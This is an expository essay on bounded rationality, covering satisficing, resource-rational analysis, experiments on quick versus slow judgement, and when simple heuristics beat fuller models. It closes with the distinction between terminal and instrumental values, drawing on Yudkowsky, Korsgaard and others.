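Someone can make better choices with every extra hour of thought and still be best off stopping after one hour. *Pause before action* (2025) found the same pattern in a computer simulation. When thinking carried no penalty, the benefit kept rising with more thought, but more and more slowly. When the penalty grew steadily with more thought, the net benefit peaked and then fell.

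Some research isn't worth doing even if it takes no time or money. If an answer were right only 60% of the time, a favorable one would raise B's expected value to 60, the same as A's, so the person would gain nothing by acting on it.

### Rationality for limited minds

These calculations are easy because there are only two options. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually can't work out the best option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, one of his examples was chess. To calculate the best move exactly using the standard method from game theory, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

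Everyday plans can also have too many combinations to check. Someone with 30 yes-or-no decisions to make about the coming month has more than a billion possible combinations, and checking them all at one second each would take about 34 years. Neither example proves that a shortcut to the exact answer is impossible, but a person who has to decide today can only use the methods they have.

Simon proposed a theory of "bounded rationality", meaning rationality for agents with limited time, information and computing power. His best-known suggestion was satisficing, which means setting a standard for what is good enough and taking the first option that meets it. Someone selling a car might decide to accept the first offer above $5,000 instead of trying to predict every offer that might come. They then only need to compare each offer with that figure as it arrives.

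The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, saw a related problem with the theory. It implies that people know every logical consequence of what they know. A person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would therefore have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage called this wasteful and wondered whether the theory could account for the time and effort of thinking, though he suspected that this would lead to paradox. His example makes Gigerenzer's story about the bridegroom less of a caricature than Galef suggests, because the standard theory leaves out the effort of the calculation it requires, which a sensible person would take into account.

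The exact theory may still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to Peano's axioms, the short list of principles that define whole-number arithmetic. The axioms determine which sums are correct, but nobody would use them to teach a child to add. Similarly, expected utility can describe what a good choice is without being a good procedure for making one.

Philosophers disagree about whether the ideal also counts as a kind of rationality. Ralph Wedgwood illustrates ideally rational belief with an imagined angel inside the thinker's head who can do any calculation. Thorstad leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality and that it depends on a thinker's limits. *Inquiry under bounds*, a series of blog posts, supports this view by observing that pure rules of coherence apply equally to toddlers and toads, whose minds are very different. The two-part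 account fits Thorstad's view better, since a method that nobody can carry out won't systematically achieve anyone's values.

Simon's "good enough" leaves open how good is enough. The resource-rational approach gives an answer by looking for the best possible use of limited computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the methods a particular brain can run and score each one by its results minus its costs:

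value of a method = expected utility of its result − expected cost of the thinking

The most rational method is the one with the highest score. In the research example, one hour of research scores highest, at 63, compared with none, two hours or three. The score also accounts for whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Computer scientists had already applied the idea to machines. They call a program "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same hardware. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always attainable, because it compares a program only with others that the machine could run.

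*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes psychologists as disappointed by people's errors and computer scientists as impressed by how efficiently people solve so many kinds of problem. On this approach, both the errors and the efficiency may result from limited resources, which force people to use heuristics that sometimes fail but also make it worthwhile for them to use their minds well.

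Recent studies have tested the idea on harder problems. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025) compared people's behavior on a moderately complex task with models of perfect, limited and poor strategies. People mostly worked through one branch of possibilities at a time and reconsidered a rejected branch when necessary. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) describes a model that simulates quick, shallow rounds of play to judge unfamiliar games. It ran about 700 times faster than a model of an expert player, and its judgments still correlated well with the mathematically best analysis. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to reading in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, and Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026) cover it at book length in *The Rational Use of Cognitive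 Resources*.

This approach risks circularity, because almost any behavior looks optimal if a researcher can freely choose how much time and effort to assume thinking takes. Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising the assumed limits when a model's predictions fail, which increases this risk, though they also allow researchers to conclude that people fall short of optimal. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and describe their approach as a tool for building models rather than a new standard for judging people.

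A better safeguard is to measure independently how much a person loses by thinking longer. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) did this in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, using about 12.5 million timed games. For each position, they used a chess program to find the best move according to a very shallow search and the best move according to a deep one. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference between the two moves in the player's chance of winning. They measured the loss from using time by how much players' actual chances of winning fell as their clocks ran down.

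Players thought longer when thinking was more useful. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on positions where a deeper search improved the chance of winning by 40 percentage points than on positions where it made no difference. In one-minute games, the increase was about 0.67 seconds. Players also slowed down when several moves looked close, even if a deeper search confirmed the obvious move, as one would expect of people who can't know in advance whether thinking will help. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, though the difference was modest.

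The match with ideal timing was far from perfect. Given the measured drawbacks of using up time, players should have moved faster and faster as their time ran out, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. Russek and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people plan their opening moves in advance. The study also doesn't show how players decide when to think. They may simply slow down when a position feels difficult, which would still be a good method if those are usually the positions where thinking helps.

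### Deciding how long to decide

Savage's fear of paradox was reasonable, because deciding how long to think is itself a decision. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes someone choosing how much to save for retirement this year. They could first choose a way of deciding, such as making detailed projections or following a rule of thumb. But there are different ways to choose between those methods, different ways to choose among those ways, and so on. If every rational choice required an earlier rational choice about how to make it, nobody could begin.

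Some theorists treat the whole endless series as one enormous problem and try to prove that it has a solution. This approach doesn't suit people with limited minds, who would be even less able to solve that problem than the original one. Jon Elster suggested that at some point a person should stop deliberating and act, by satisficing. Thorstad agrees about stopping but doubts that satisficing explains why stopping is rational, since a satisficer has to set a standard and an order in which to look at the options, and could deliberate about both.

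Thorstad himself treats each level as a separate problem. How much to save is one question and how to decide that is another, and a person can answer either well without having thought about the levels above it. People probably face only the first few levels, since they can't do much reasoning about reasoning about reasoning. Even if they could, the best thing to do at the twelfth level would be nothing. At the levels they do face, they often rely on feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something is wrong. Lieder and Griffiths add that people seldom have to work out the best method for themselves, because evolution and experience have already given them workable ones.

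The regress depends on the assumption that a choice is rational only if the person first chose rationally how to make it. The two-part account gives no reason to accept this. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road uses an excellent method without stopping to choose it.

There is also a limit to what people can gain by deliberating about whether to deliberate. Suppose the hour of research in the earlier example costs 15, so that doing it is better than skipping it by 5. A person who spends 6 on working out whether to do the research will end up worse off than if they had skipped it at once, whatever they conclude. So it makes sense to settle most such questions by habit, though habits can be bad, particularly in new surroundings. Someone who learned to decide quickly in a job where mistakes did little harm may need to learn to slow down in one where they do more.

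### Good rules and bad choices

Thorstad's second puzzle arises even for people with good habits. A woman booking a hotel room for a conference decides to take the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible way to book a room, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 hotel with a generous rewards program because it is six miles away, and she ends up in a barely adequate room for nearly $150.

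Suppose comparing every hotel would take her an hour, which she values at $40, and would on average find a room worth $15 more to her. Her rule then saves her an average of $25 a trip. But on this trip the better hotel was worth $70 more to her than the one she booked, so a full comparison would have left her $30 better off. The rule was worth following even though it led her to a choice that was bad by her own values.

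The economist Frank Knight accepted the apparent contradiction, writing in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Simon avoided the contradiction by calling behavior rational, in the procedural sense, when it results from appropriate deliberation. By that definition, the booking would be rational because it followed a rule that resulted from appropriate deliberation.

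Thorstad thinks Simon's answer would make too many mistakes count as rational, and illustrates this with the bat-and-ball problem. Checking every quick answer would take a lot of effort, so it is sensible to accept most of them unchecked, even though a few will be wrong. If a sensible policy about when to check made the resulting answers rational, "10 cents" would be a rational answer. But people who see the sum worked out take their answer back rather than defend it on the grounds that checking takes effort.

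Michael Slote suggested lowering the standard for actions, so that a good enough choice counts as rational even when a better one is available. In his example, a woman sells her house for a price that satisfies her, although she could get more without delay or added risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see why she should turn down free money, which she could at least give to charity. If she has any use for the money, she is doing worse by her own values and saving no effort in return. Slote's suggestion therefore lacks the original appeal of satisficing, which was to save people the trouble of looking for something better.

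Thorstad would judge the rule and the booking separately, each by whether it was the best available. Saving an hour of thought counts in favor of the rule, but not the room, which is no more comfortable for having been easy to find. So the woman was rational to use the rule but irrational to book the room.

This is a better answer than Knight's or Simon's, but one of Thorstad's arguments for it is weak. He imagines a mother who is so busy finding money for food and electricity that she borrows too much, and her family loses its home. He says her family can blame her, so she must have acted irrationally. Many people would say instead that she isn't to blame, even if her decision was a mistake, because she was giving all her attention to the most urgent problems.

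The verdict on the hotel booking also depends on what the woman saw. If she set the website to hide hotels more than five miles away, she never knew about the better one. Like Lois with her contaminated fish, she chose well on the evidence she had, and it seems harsh to call her booking irrational. If she read the listing and rejected the hotel for being a mile too far, she had good evidence that it was better and failed to use it. Thorstad's verdict fits this second version much better.

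Either way, she should change her mind if a colleague tells her about the better hotel while she can still cancel for free. Her rule was worth following because it saved her an hour of searching. Now that someone else has done the searching, comparing the two rooms takes only a moment.

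## What experiments show about quick and slow judgement

The bat-and-ball problem is the standard example of a quick answer that is wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. People who say 10 cents have subtracted the $1 difference from the total, which leaves the price of two balls. Subtraction would be the right method if the bat simply cost $1.

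*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a post on the history of the problem, cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of participants solved it. The usual explanation is that System 1 produces the answer "10 cents" and people don't use System 2 to check it. But that doesn't explain all the errors, because more time is little use to someone who can't see how to set up the problem. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, participants got an average of 2.7 out of eight similar puzzles right. After being told which answers were wrong and trying again, they averaged 3.9, so they corrected only about 1.2 of their 5.3 errors.

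### First answers and second thoughts

A slow correct answer doesn't show what the person thought of first. Someone who says "5 cents" after 20 seconds may have started with "10 cents" and corrected it, or may never have considered it. Psychologists separate these possibilities with the two-response method. Participants first answer as fast as they can, often against a deadline and while holding something else in memory, so they have little chance to deliberate. They then answer the same problem again, taking as long as they like.

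Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used this method in four online experiments with 419 people. Some problems set a stereotype against the numbers. For example, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person drawn at random is strong. Is the person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? Suppose 80% of the boxers are strong but only 20% of the engineers. The group then contains 4 strong boxers and 199 strong engineers, so the person is far more likely to be an engineer. Other problems set belief against logic, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion that roses are flowers is true, but it doesn't follow from the first two statements.

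In the strictest experiment, participants had three seconds to give their first answer, about as long as other people had needed just to read the question and click. They also had to remember a pattern of four dots. The table averages the four experiments:

| First answer | Final answer | Stereotype problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57% | 48% |
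| Wrong | Right | 10% | 6% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 4% |

When the final answer was right, the first answer had usually been right too (74.8% of the time on the stereotype problems and 87.6% on the logic problems). People also sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one, so thinking longer raised accuracy by only about 7 percentage points on the stereotype problems and 2 on the logic problems.

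In its report on the study, the magazine The Psychologist raised two possible objections. Participants may have deliberated before their first answer, or they may have been guessing. If deliberation had produced the correct first answers, the deadline and the memory task should have made them rarer, but they didn't. Guessing doesn't fit the results either. About a third of first answers to the stereotype problems were right. A guess between two options is right half the time, so guessing could explain this only if about two-thirds of the answers were guesses. But then about a third of first answers would have been wrong on the easy versions, where the stereotype and the numbers agree, and fewer than one in ten were.

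Later studies found similar results with other tasks. According to *Metareasoning*, an overview of research on how people monitor their own thinking, most people who solved an item on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, had already answered it correctly under time pressure or mental load. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* found that the same was often true of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) used the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, forgetting that it was Noah, but those who notice the error don't necessarily need to deliberate. *The smart intuitor*, by Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, found that people with greater cognitive capacity did better mainly because their first answers were more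 often right. Capacity correlated more strongly with being right at once (0.44) than with correcting a wrong first answer (0.22).

Many correct answers come quickly, but researchers still disagree about how people reach them. One theory is that people have practiced simple logic and arithmetic so much that they apply them automatically. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) supports this theory. The rival theory is that people respond to surface features that happen to go with valid arguments, such as matching words. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences: All heuristics, no logic* (2025) supports that one. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) proposes a test. If people have logical intuitions, training in logic should make them less responsive to arguments that only look logical, but if they are matching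 features, it should make little difference. If they are matching features, their quick answers may also be less reliable on unfamiliar problems, where those features may mislead.

### Training the first answer

Perhaps people can learn to get more of their first answers right. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) tested a training session that took less than five minutes. Participants tried three problems and, after each one, read a short explanation of the right answer and the common mistake. A control group tried the same problems without explanations. One study, with 101 people, used stereotype problems like the one about the boxers, and the other, with 100, used conjunction problems like the one about Bill the accountant.

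Training raised the share of correct first answers by 48 percentage points on the stereotype problems, compared with 6 in the control group. On the conjunction problems the gains were 44 and about 3 points. Two months later, 34 of the people trained on stereotype problems and 41 of those trained on conjunction problems came back for another test. Their results were:

| Correct answers | Before training | Just after | Two months later |
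|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype problems, first answer | 28% | 77% | 59% |
| Stereotype problems, final answer | 53% | 87% | 81% |
| Conjunction problems, first answer | 14% | 63% | 43% |
| Conjunction problems, final answer | 5% | 63% | 34% |

By the later test, about a third to two-fifths of the improvement in first answers had faded. The control groups didn't take that test, so practice may explain some of the remaining improvement. It probably doesn't explain much, because practice without explanations had helped little in the first session.

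The conjunction problems also show that extra time can make answers worse. Before training, people were right 14% of the time at first and 5% after thinking it over. Some of the correct first answers may have been hurried guesses, but the extra time didn't help people who were using the wrong method.

People who learned to solve stereotype problems in the training got no better at conjunction problems, and vice versa. They still did well on easy problems where the obvious answer was correct, so they hadn't just learned to distrust their first thought. Boissin and colleagues suggest that most participants already knew the principles and needed only a reminder of when to apply them.

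Deliberation still has uses. The trained participants had unlimited time to study the explanations, and *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* points out that slow thinking has several functions, including justifying an answer, which may matter when other people need convincing. But people seem to overrate slowness. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning* reports experiments in which participants consistently rated deliberation above intuition. They preferred the slow reasoner even when the researchers described both reasoners as equally accurate, according to PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*.

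### Does distraction improve hard choices?

In the 2000s, the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis claimed the opposite, that people make complicated choices better if they stop thinking about the problem and let their unconscious mind work on it. In a typical experiment, participants read 12 facts about each of four cars. Some then thought about the cars for a few minutes, while others did an unrelated puzzle. Across six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated.

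Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the experiment with 399 psychology students, using the conditions that supporters had identified as most favorable to the effect. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after a word-search puzzle. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that chance could easily produce. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. The researchers calculated that these results were about eight times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has the sort of benefit that the six earlier experiments suggested.

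They also compared 61 results from published experiments and found that the significant benefits came from studies with small samples. A small sample can easily produce a large difference by chance when each person makes only one choice. Suppose half of all people choose correctly, whichever group they are in. With 20 people in each group, the groups will differ by more than about 30 percentage points one time in 20. With 200 in each group, a difference above about 10 points is equally rare. If journals mostly publish the striking results, the published studies will suggest an effect that doesn't exist.

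The replication doesn't support long deliberation either. Students who could take as long as they liked spent 23 seconds on average, and those who chose correctly hadn't thought for longer than the others. They may have already formed an opinion while reading, and they couldn't look at the facts again. Someone buying a real car can make a list and check it, so careful thought may help them more.

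These experiments also have a problem with how they measure a good choice. The researchers defined the best car as the one with the most desirable features, counting every feature equally. On the two-part account, the right choice depends on what the student values, so a student who cared mostly about mileage might reasonably prefer another car. The researchers would count that as a mistake.

### Reasoning towards one's politics

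People can also put careful reasoning to bad use. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. In one version, it showed what happened to patients with a rash:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved for 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream, or 75%, and for 107 of the 128 who didn't, or 84%. The patients without the cream did better, although the large number 223 makes the cream look effective.

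People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same figures presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points among those with strong number skills and about 25 among those with weak ones. Kahan and colleagues attributed this to selective effort. In their account, skilled people who dislike what the table seems to show do the division and find the mistake, while skilled people who like it stop there.

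The larger gap may arise simply because people with weak number skills seldom find the right answer on any topic, which leaves less room for politics to make a difference. Later studies also cast doubt on the finding. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) found that politics biased people's answers but did not find that it biased skilled people more. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the figures before choosing one, the more skilled were more likely to accept the correct interpretation even if it contradicted their beliefs. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans. So there is good reason to think that politics can distort how people read evidence, but little reason to think that skill makes this worse.

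### When to trust intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to intuition from opposite directions. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors, while Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely agreed. An expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold:

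1. The environment is regular enough that the available cues really do help to predict what will happen.
2. The expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues.

An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. A poker player can't know the next card, but the odds are stable and the player soon sees who won. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein doubted that anyone, however experienced, could develop reliable intuitions about long-term political events or the future price of individual stocks.

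Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. Every new case made him more confident. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the expert's environment and experience, not by how sure the expert feels.

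Experts can do worse when they think longer or pay closer attention to what they are doing. *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, 2011) cites a study in which experienced handball players judged game scenes better with no time to think than with 45 seconds to look. It also cites experiments in which paying attention to the movements of their swing made experienced golfers less accurate but helped beginners, who still needed to learn those movements.

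### Why a simple rule can beat a fuller model

Heuristics can save time and effort, as discussed in the previous section. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues make the bolder claim that a heuristic can also be more accurate than a method that uses more information. One of their main examples is "take-the-best". To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using it starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is the national capital. If that clue favors one city, they choose that city and ignore the other clues. If it doesn't, they go on to the next most reliable clue.

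Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. Each method learned from half of the data and then made predictions about the other half:

| Method | Clues used, on average | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the new half |
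|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was better at fitting the cases it had already seen but worse at predicting new ones. Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method's predictions would be on average if it learned from many different samples. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is unpredictable and affects every method equally. A flexible model usually has low bias, but with little data it fits chance patterns in the sample, which increases its variance.

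Suppose someone predicts their commute time from two weeks of trips. A simple rule is off by 3 minutes on average, but its predictions change little between samples, with a variance of 1. A detailed model has no bias but a variance of 16. Leaving out noise, the rule's expected squared error is 3² + 1 = 10 and the model's is 16, so the rule is better. If both variances fall to a quarter after eight weeks, with four times as many trips, the rule's error is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25 and the model's is 4, so the model is better. The rule was better at first because there were too few trips to fit the detailed model reliably.

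Ignoring information isn't necessarily best in itself, however. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love treated regression and heuristics such as take-the-best as two ends of a range. In all their simulations, the best method lay between the two, giving weaker clues less influence without discarding them. A person without a computer may find that hard to do, though, so the heuristic may still be the best method they can use.

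People can apply a simple rule slowly and deliberately, as well as quickly and unconsciously. An outfielder catches a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, usually without knowing it. Sailors deliberately learn the same principle, that if another boat stays at a constant angle, the two are on course to collide. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer conclude that deliberate judgments aren't generally more accurate than intuitive ones, and that accuracy depends on how well a rule fits its environment, which they call its "ecological rationality". The experiments on speed support this, since neither quick nor slow thinking is more accurate in general. A method that works well on one problem can fail on a similar-looking one, as subtraction does with the bat and the ball.

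Take-the-best tends to do well when one clue is much more informative than the rest and the clues overlap, because the clues it ignores would add little. When the clues are about equally useful and mostly independent, counting how many favor each option tends to do better. People can learn from experience which strategy works better. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer describe, the share of judgments that matched take-the-best rose from 28% to 71% during the task when some clues were much more reliable than others, and fell to 12% when the clues were about equally reliable.

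## Terminal and instrumental values

In the car-choosing experiments, the researchers counted every desirable feature equally, but real buyers want features for different reasons. A buyer may care about good mileage only because it saves money, but enjoy a smooth ride for its own sake. If gas became free, this buyer would stop caring about mileage but enjoy the smooth ride as much as before.

For this buyer, a smooth ride is a terminal value. Good mileage is an instrumental value, wanted only for what the buyer expects it to lead to. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. To reach the supermarket, the shopper has to drive, which means getting into the car, which takes keys, so the shopper pockets the keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the store. The shopper no longer has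 any reason to drive there, open the car door or carry the keys, and puts the keys back. The shopper still wants chocolate, though, and orders a chocolate pizza.

People rarely lose track of plans like this one, but Yudkowsky thinks they get confused when they discuss goals in the abstract, partly because English uses the word "want" for both terminal and instrumental values. A man whose sister has pneumonia may say "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin". If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her.

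A person may act against a terminal value when the consequences are bad enough, because one terminal value can outweigh another. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, Yudkowsky would weep and let her die. Her survival is still a terminal value for him, because his reason for wanting it doesn't come from anything it leads to.

### The penicillin calculation

Yudkowsky makes the distinction precise with a simple model of a decision. It has a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility for each outcome and a probability for each outcome given each action. In the penicillin case, he gives the sister's survival a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0:

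| Action | Chance she lives | Chance she dies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Don't give penicillin | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last column uses the expected-utility formula from earlier. Utility applies to outcomes and expected utility to actions, so they are different quantities even though both are numbers.

Penicillin has no utility of its own here. Its instrumental value is the difference it makes, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which depends on the brother's beliefs about cause and effect. If he learns that the infection resists penicillin, so that his sister's chance of survival is 0.3 with or without it, the drug's instrumental value falls to zero, though her life matters to him as much as before. If he comes to believe that the drug would cut her chance to 0.1, its instrumental value is −0.2.

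The same reasoning works for earlier steps in a plan. Suppose he has no penicillin at home, and there is an 80% chance that the pharmacy has some. Going there gives his sister a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 chance of living, so the trip is worth 0.78 − 0.3 = 0.48. Adding this to the 0.6 for the drug would count the same improvement in her chances twice.

Someone who could work out the probability of every final outcome for every possible plan could pick the best plan without instrumental values. Instrumental values help people who can't do this. Suppose there are 20 ways to get to the supermarket and 20 ways to shop once there, which makes 400 complete plans to compare. A shopper who treats "being at the supermarket" as a goal can choose the best route and then the best way to shop, comparing only 40 options.

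This shortcut works only if the way a person reaches the first goal doesn't spoil the next one. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who could get into their car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. Getting into the car normally helps them drive to the store, but not if doing so wrecks the car. He concludes that people should drop an instrumental value when it doesn't lead to the outcomes they care about, and go back to considering those outcomes directly.

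In *Means and Ends*, Gloor (2015) applies this to things that are hard to measure. It can make sense to aim at something measurable that usually goes along with what one really wants, as long as one stops when the two no longer go together. Test scores, for example, are a fair guide to learning until pupils start memorizing the answers.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that anything important must be a terminal value. A creature that cared only about passing on its genes would still eat in order to survive and reproduce, just as people open car doors when they need to without valuing open doors for their own sake. Yudkowsky mentions the mistaken idea that such a creature would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake.

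### Is a mother who dies for her child selfish?

The distinction helps with an old argument that everyone is ultimately selfish. In Yudkowsky's version, a philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants to believe that he is doing well, because this belief makes her happy. Someone objects that she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck, which wouldn't make her happy. The philosopher replies that she still valued that choice above the others because of the importance she attached to it.

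This reply changes the subject from utilities to expected utility. The philosopher began by claiming that outcomes matter to the mother only because of how they leave her feeling. The reply amounts to the claim that she took the action she rated highest. Anyone who follows the expected-utility rule does that, whatever they care about, so the reply can't show that the mother is selfish.

A thought in the mother's own mind caused her to act, as the philosopher might add, but the thought was about her son. She had to imagine him alive to decide to save him, but that doesn't mean imagining him alive was what she wanted. Suppose she had to choose between a future where her son lives but she believes he is dead, and one where he dies but she believes he is well. If she cared only about her own feelings, she would choose the second. Many parents would choose the first, though it would make them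 miserable.

None of this proves that the mother in front of the truck was unselfish, since she may have preferred death to the terrible guilt she expected. We could test this by offering her another choice, which is to stand back and take a pill that would make her forget she ever had a son. If she only wanted to avoid guilt, the pill would do just as well. If she would still jump, she wants her son to live for his own sake. Yudkowsky's model can describe either mother, so we need evidence to find out how many people are like each of them.

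### What people disagree about when they argue over guns

Many moral arguments are at least partly about facts. Suppose Ann supports a ban on guns because she thinks it would reduce crime, while Ben opposes it because he thinks it would increase crime. Both want less crime, but they disagree about how to get it. Yudkowsky complains that people in this position often decide that their opponents must be sociopaths who want people to die.

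Most people also want less crime only as a means to other ends, because crime kills people and makes people unhappy. Ben may also care about freedom, either for its own sake or for what it leads to. By contrast, Yudkowsky thinks the two sides of the argument over female circumcision want different things, rather than disagreeing about the best way to treat women fairly or make them happy.

When a dispute involves both kinds of disagreement, better evidence is worth looking for but may not settle it. Suppose Ann cares only about saving lives, while Ben also values the freedom to own a gun for its own sake, as much as he values saving 300 lives a year. If good evidence showed that a gun ban would save 1,000 lives a year, both would support it, despite their different terminal values. If the evidence showed that it would save 100, Ann would support the ban and Ben would oppose it, even though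 they agreed on every fact.

### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Many writers use "intrinsic value" for what Yudkowsky calls terminal value. For example, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, in *Terminal Value*, a reference page on a sister site of Less Wrong, treat the two terms as synonyms, and do the same with "instrumental" and "extrinsic". The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that this runs together two different contrasts. According to Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, one is about how people value a thing and the other is about where its value comes from:

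- People value a thing finally if they value it for its own sake, and instrumentally if they value it for the sake of something else.
- A thing has intrinsic value if it has its value in itself, and extrinsic value if its value comes from some other source.

Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one usually wouldn't accept a warmer plastic parka instead. They might list the coat among the things they have always wanted, next to travel or adventure. So they value it partly for its own sake. But the coat's value depends on how people's bodies react to cold, on the economy and on what furs symbolize, so it would be absurd to call that value intrinsic.

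Korsgaard found the same pattern in Immanuel Kant's view of happiness. People want happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it was good only in someone with a good will. The idea may go back to the Stoics. In a discussion under Pakaluk's *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), Eric Brown argues that they thought people can value health as an end even though its value depends on other things.

Confusing the contrasts can lead back to the selfishness argument. If chess is worth playing only because people enjoy it, its value is extrinsic. Someone who equates "extrinsic" with "instrumental" will conclude that chess is only a means to pleasure. But a keen player wants to play chess, and wouldn't swap it for a drug that produced the same pleasant feeling.

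An anonymous commenter on Pakaluk's post found it odd that one contrast in Korsgaard's scheme concerns people's attitudes and the other concerns the things themselves. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, fixes this by applying both contrasts to both attitudes and things. A thing can have instrumental value that nobody recognizes, as penicillin did for thousands of years before anyone knew about it. Langton also points out that valuing something for the sake of something else doesn't always mean valuing it as a means. For example, a man called Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its connection with his marriage, neither for its own sake nor for anything the ring does.

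Once these differences are clear, it is easy to see how people's attitudes can fail to match the value that things have. Langton gives several examples:

| Thing | Where its value comes from | How someone values it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Its effects | A miser values it for its own sake |
| A person | The person themselves | A schemer values them only as a means |
| A painting by Picasso | Its connection with Picasso | A philistine values it for impressing friends |
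| A tattered teddy bear | It has none | A child values it for its own sake |

Some philosophers doubt that anything can be valuable for its own sake because of its connections to other things. The most discussed example is the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Shelly Kagan suggested that the world is richer because the pen still exists, even though its work is long over. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss the general claim that final value need not be intrinsic, and offer a dress that belonged to Princess Diana as an example. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies with a short argument:

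1. If the pen is valuable for its own sake, that is because it was useful in freeing people.
2. It was useful in that way only because something else, such as their freedom, is valuable.
3. So the pen's value comes from the value of something else, which means that the pen isn't valuable for its own sake.

Tucker thinks such things have sentimental value instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a possible reply, that being a means could itself give a thing value, whether or not the result was good. That is hard to believe about the pen, because if Lincoln had used it to sign an order extending slavery, few people would think its survival made the world richer.

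Tucker's argument is about what has value, though, while the two-part account of rationality is about what people want. A museum curator can want Lincoln's pen to survive for its own sake whether or not Tucker is right. Yudkowsky's model allows this because an outcome can include how things came about. The curator can assign a higher utility to the museum having the real pen than to it having a perfect copy, even if nobody would ever notice the difference.

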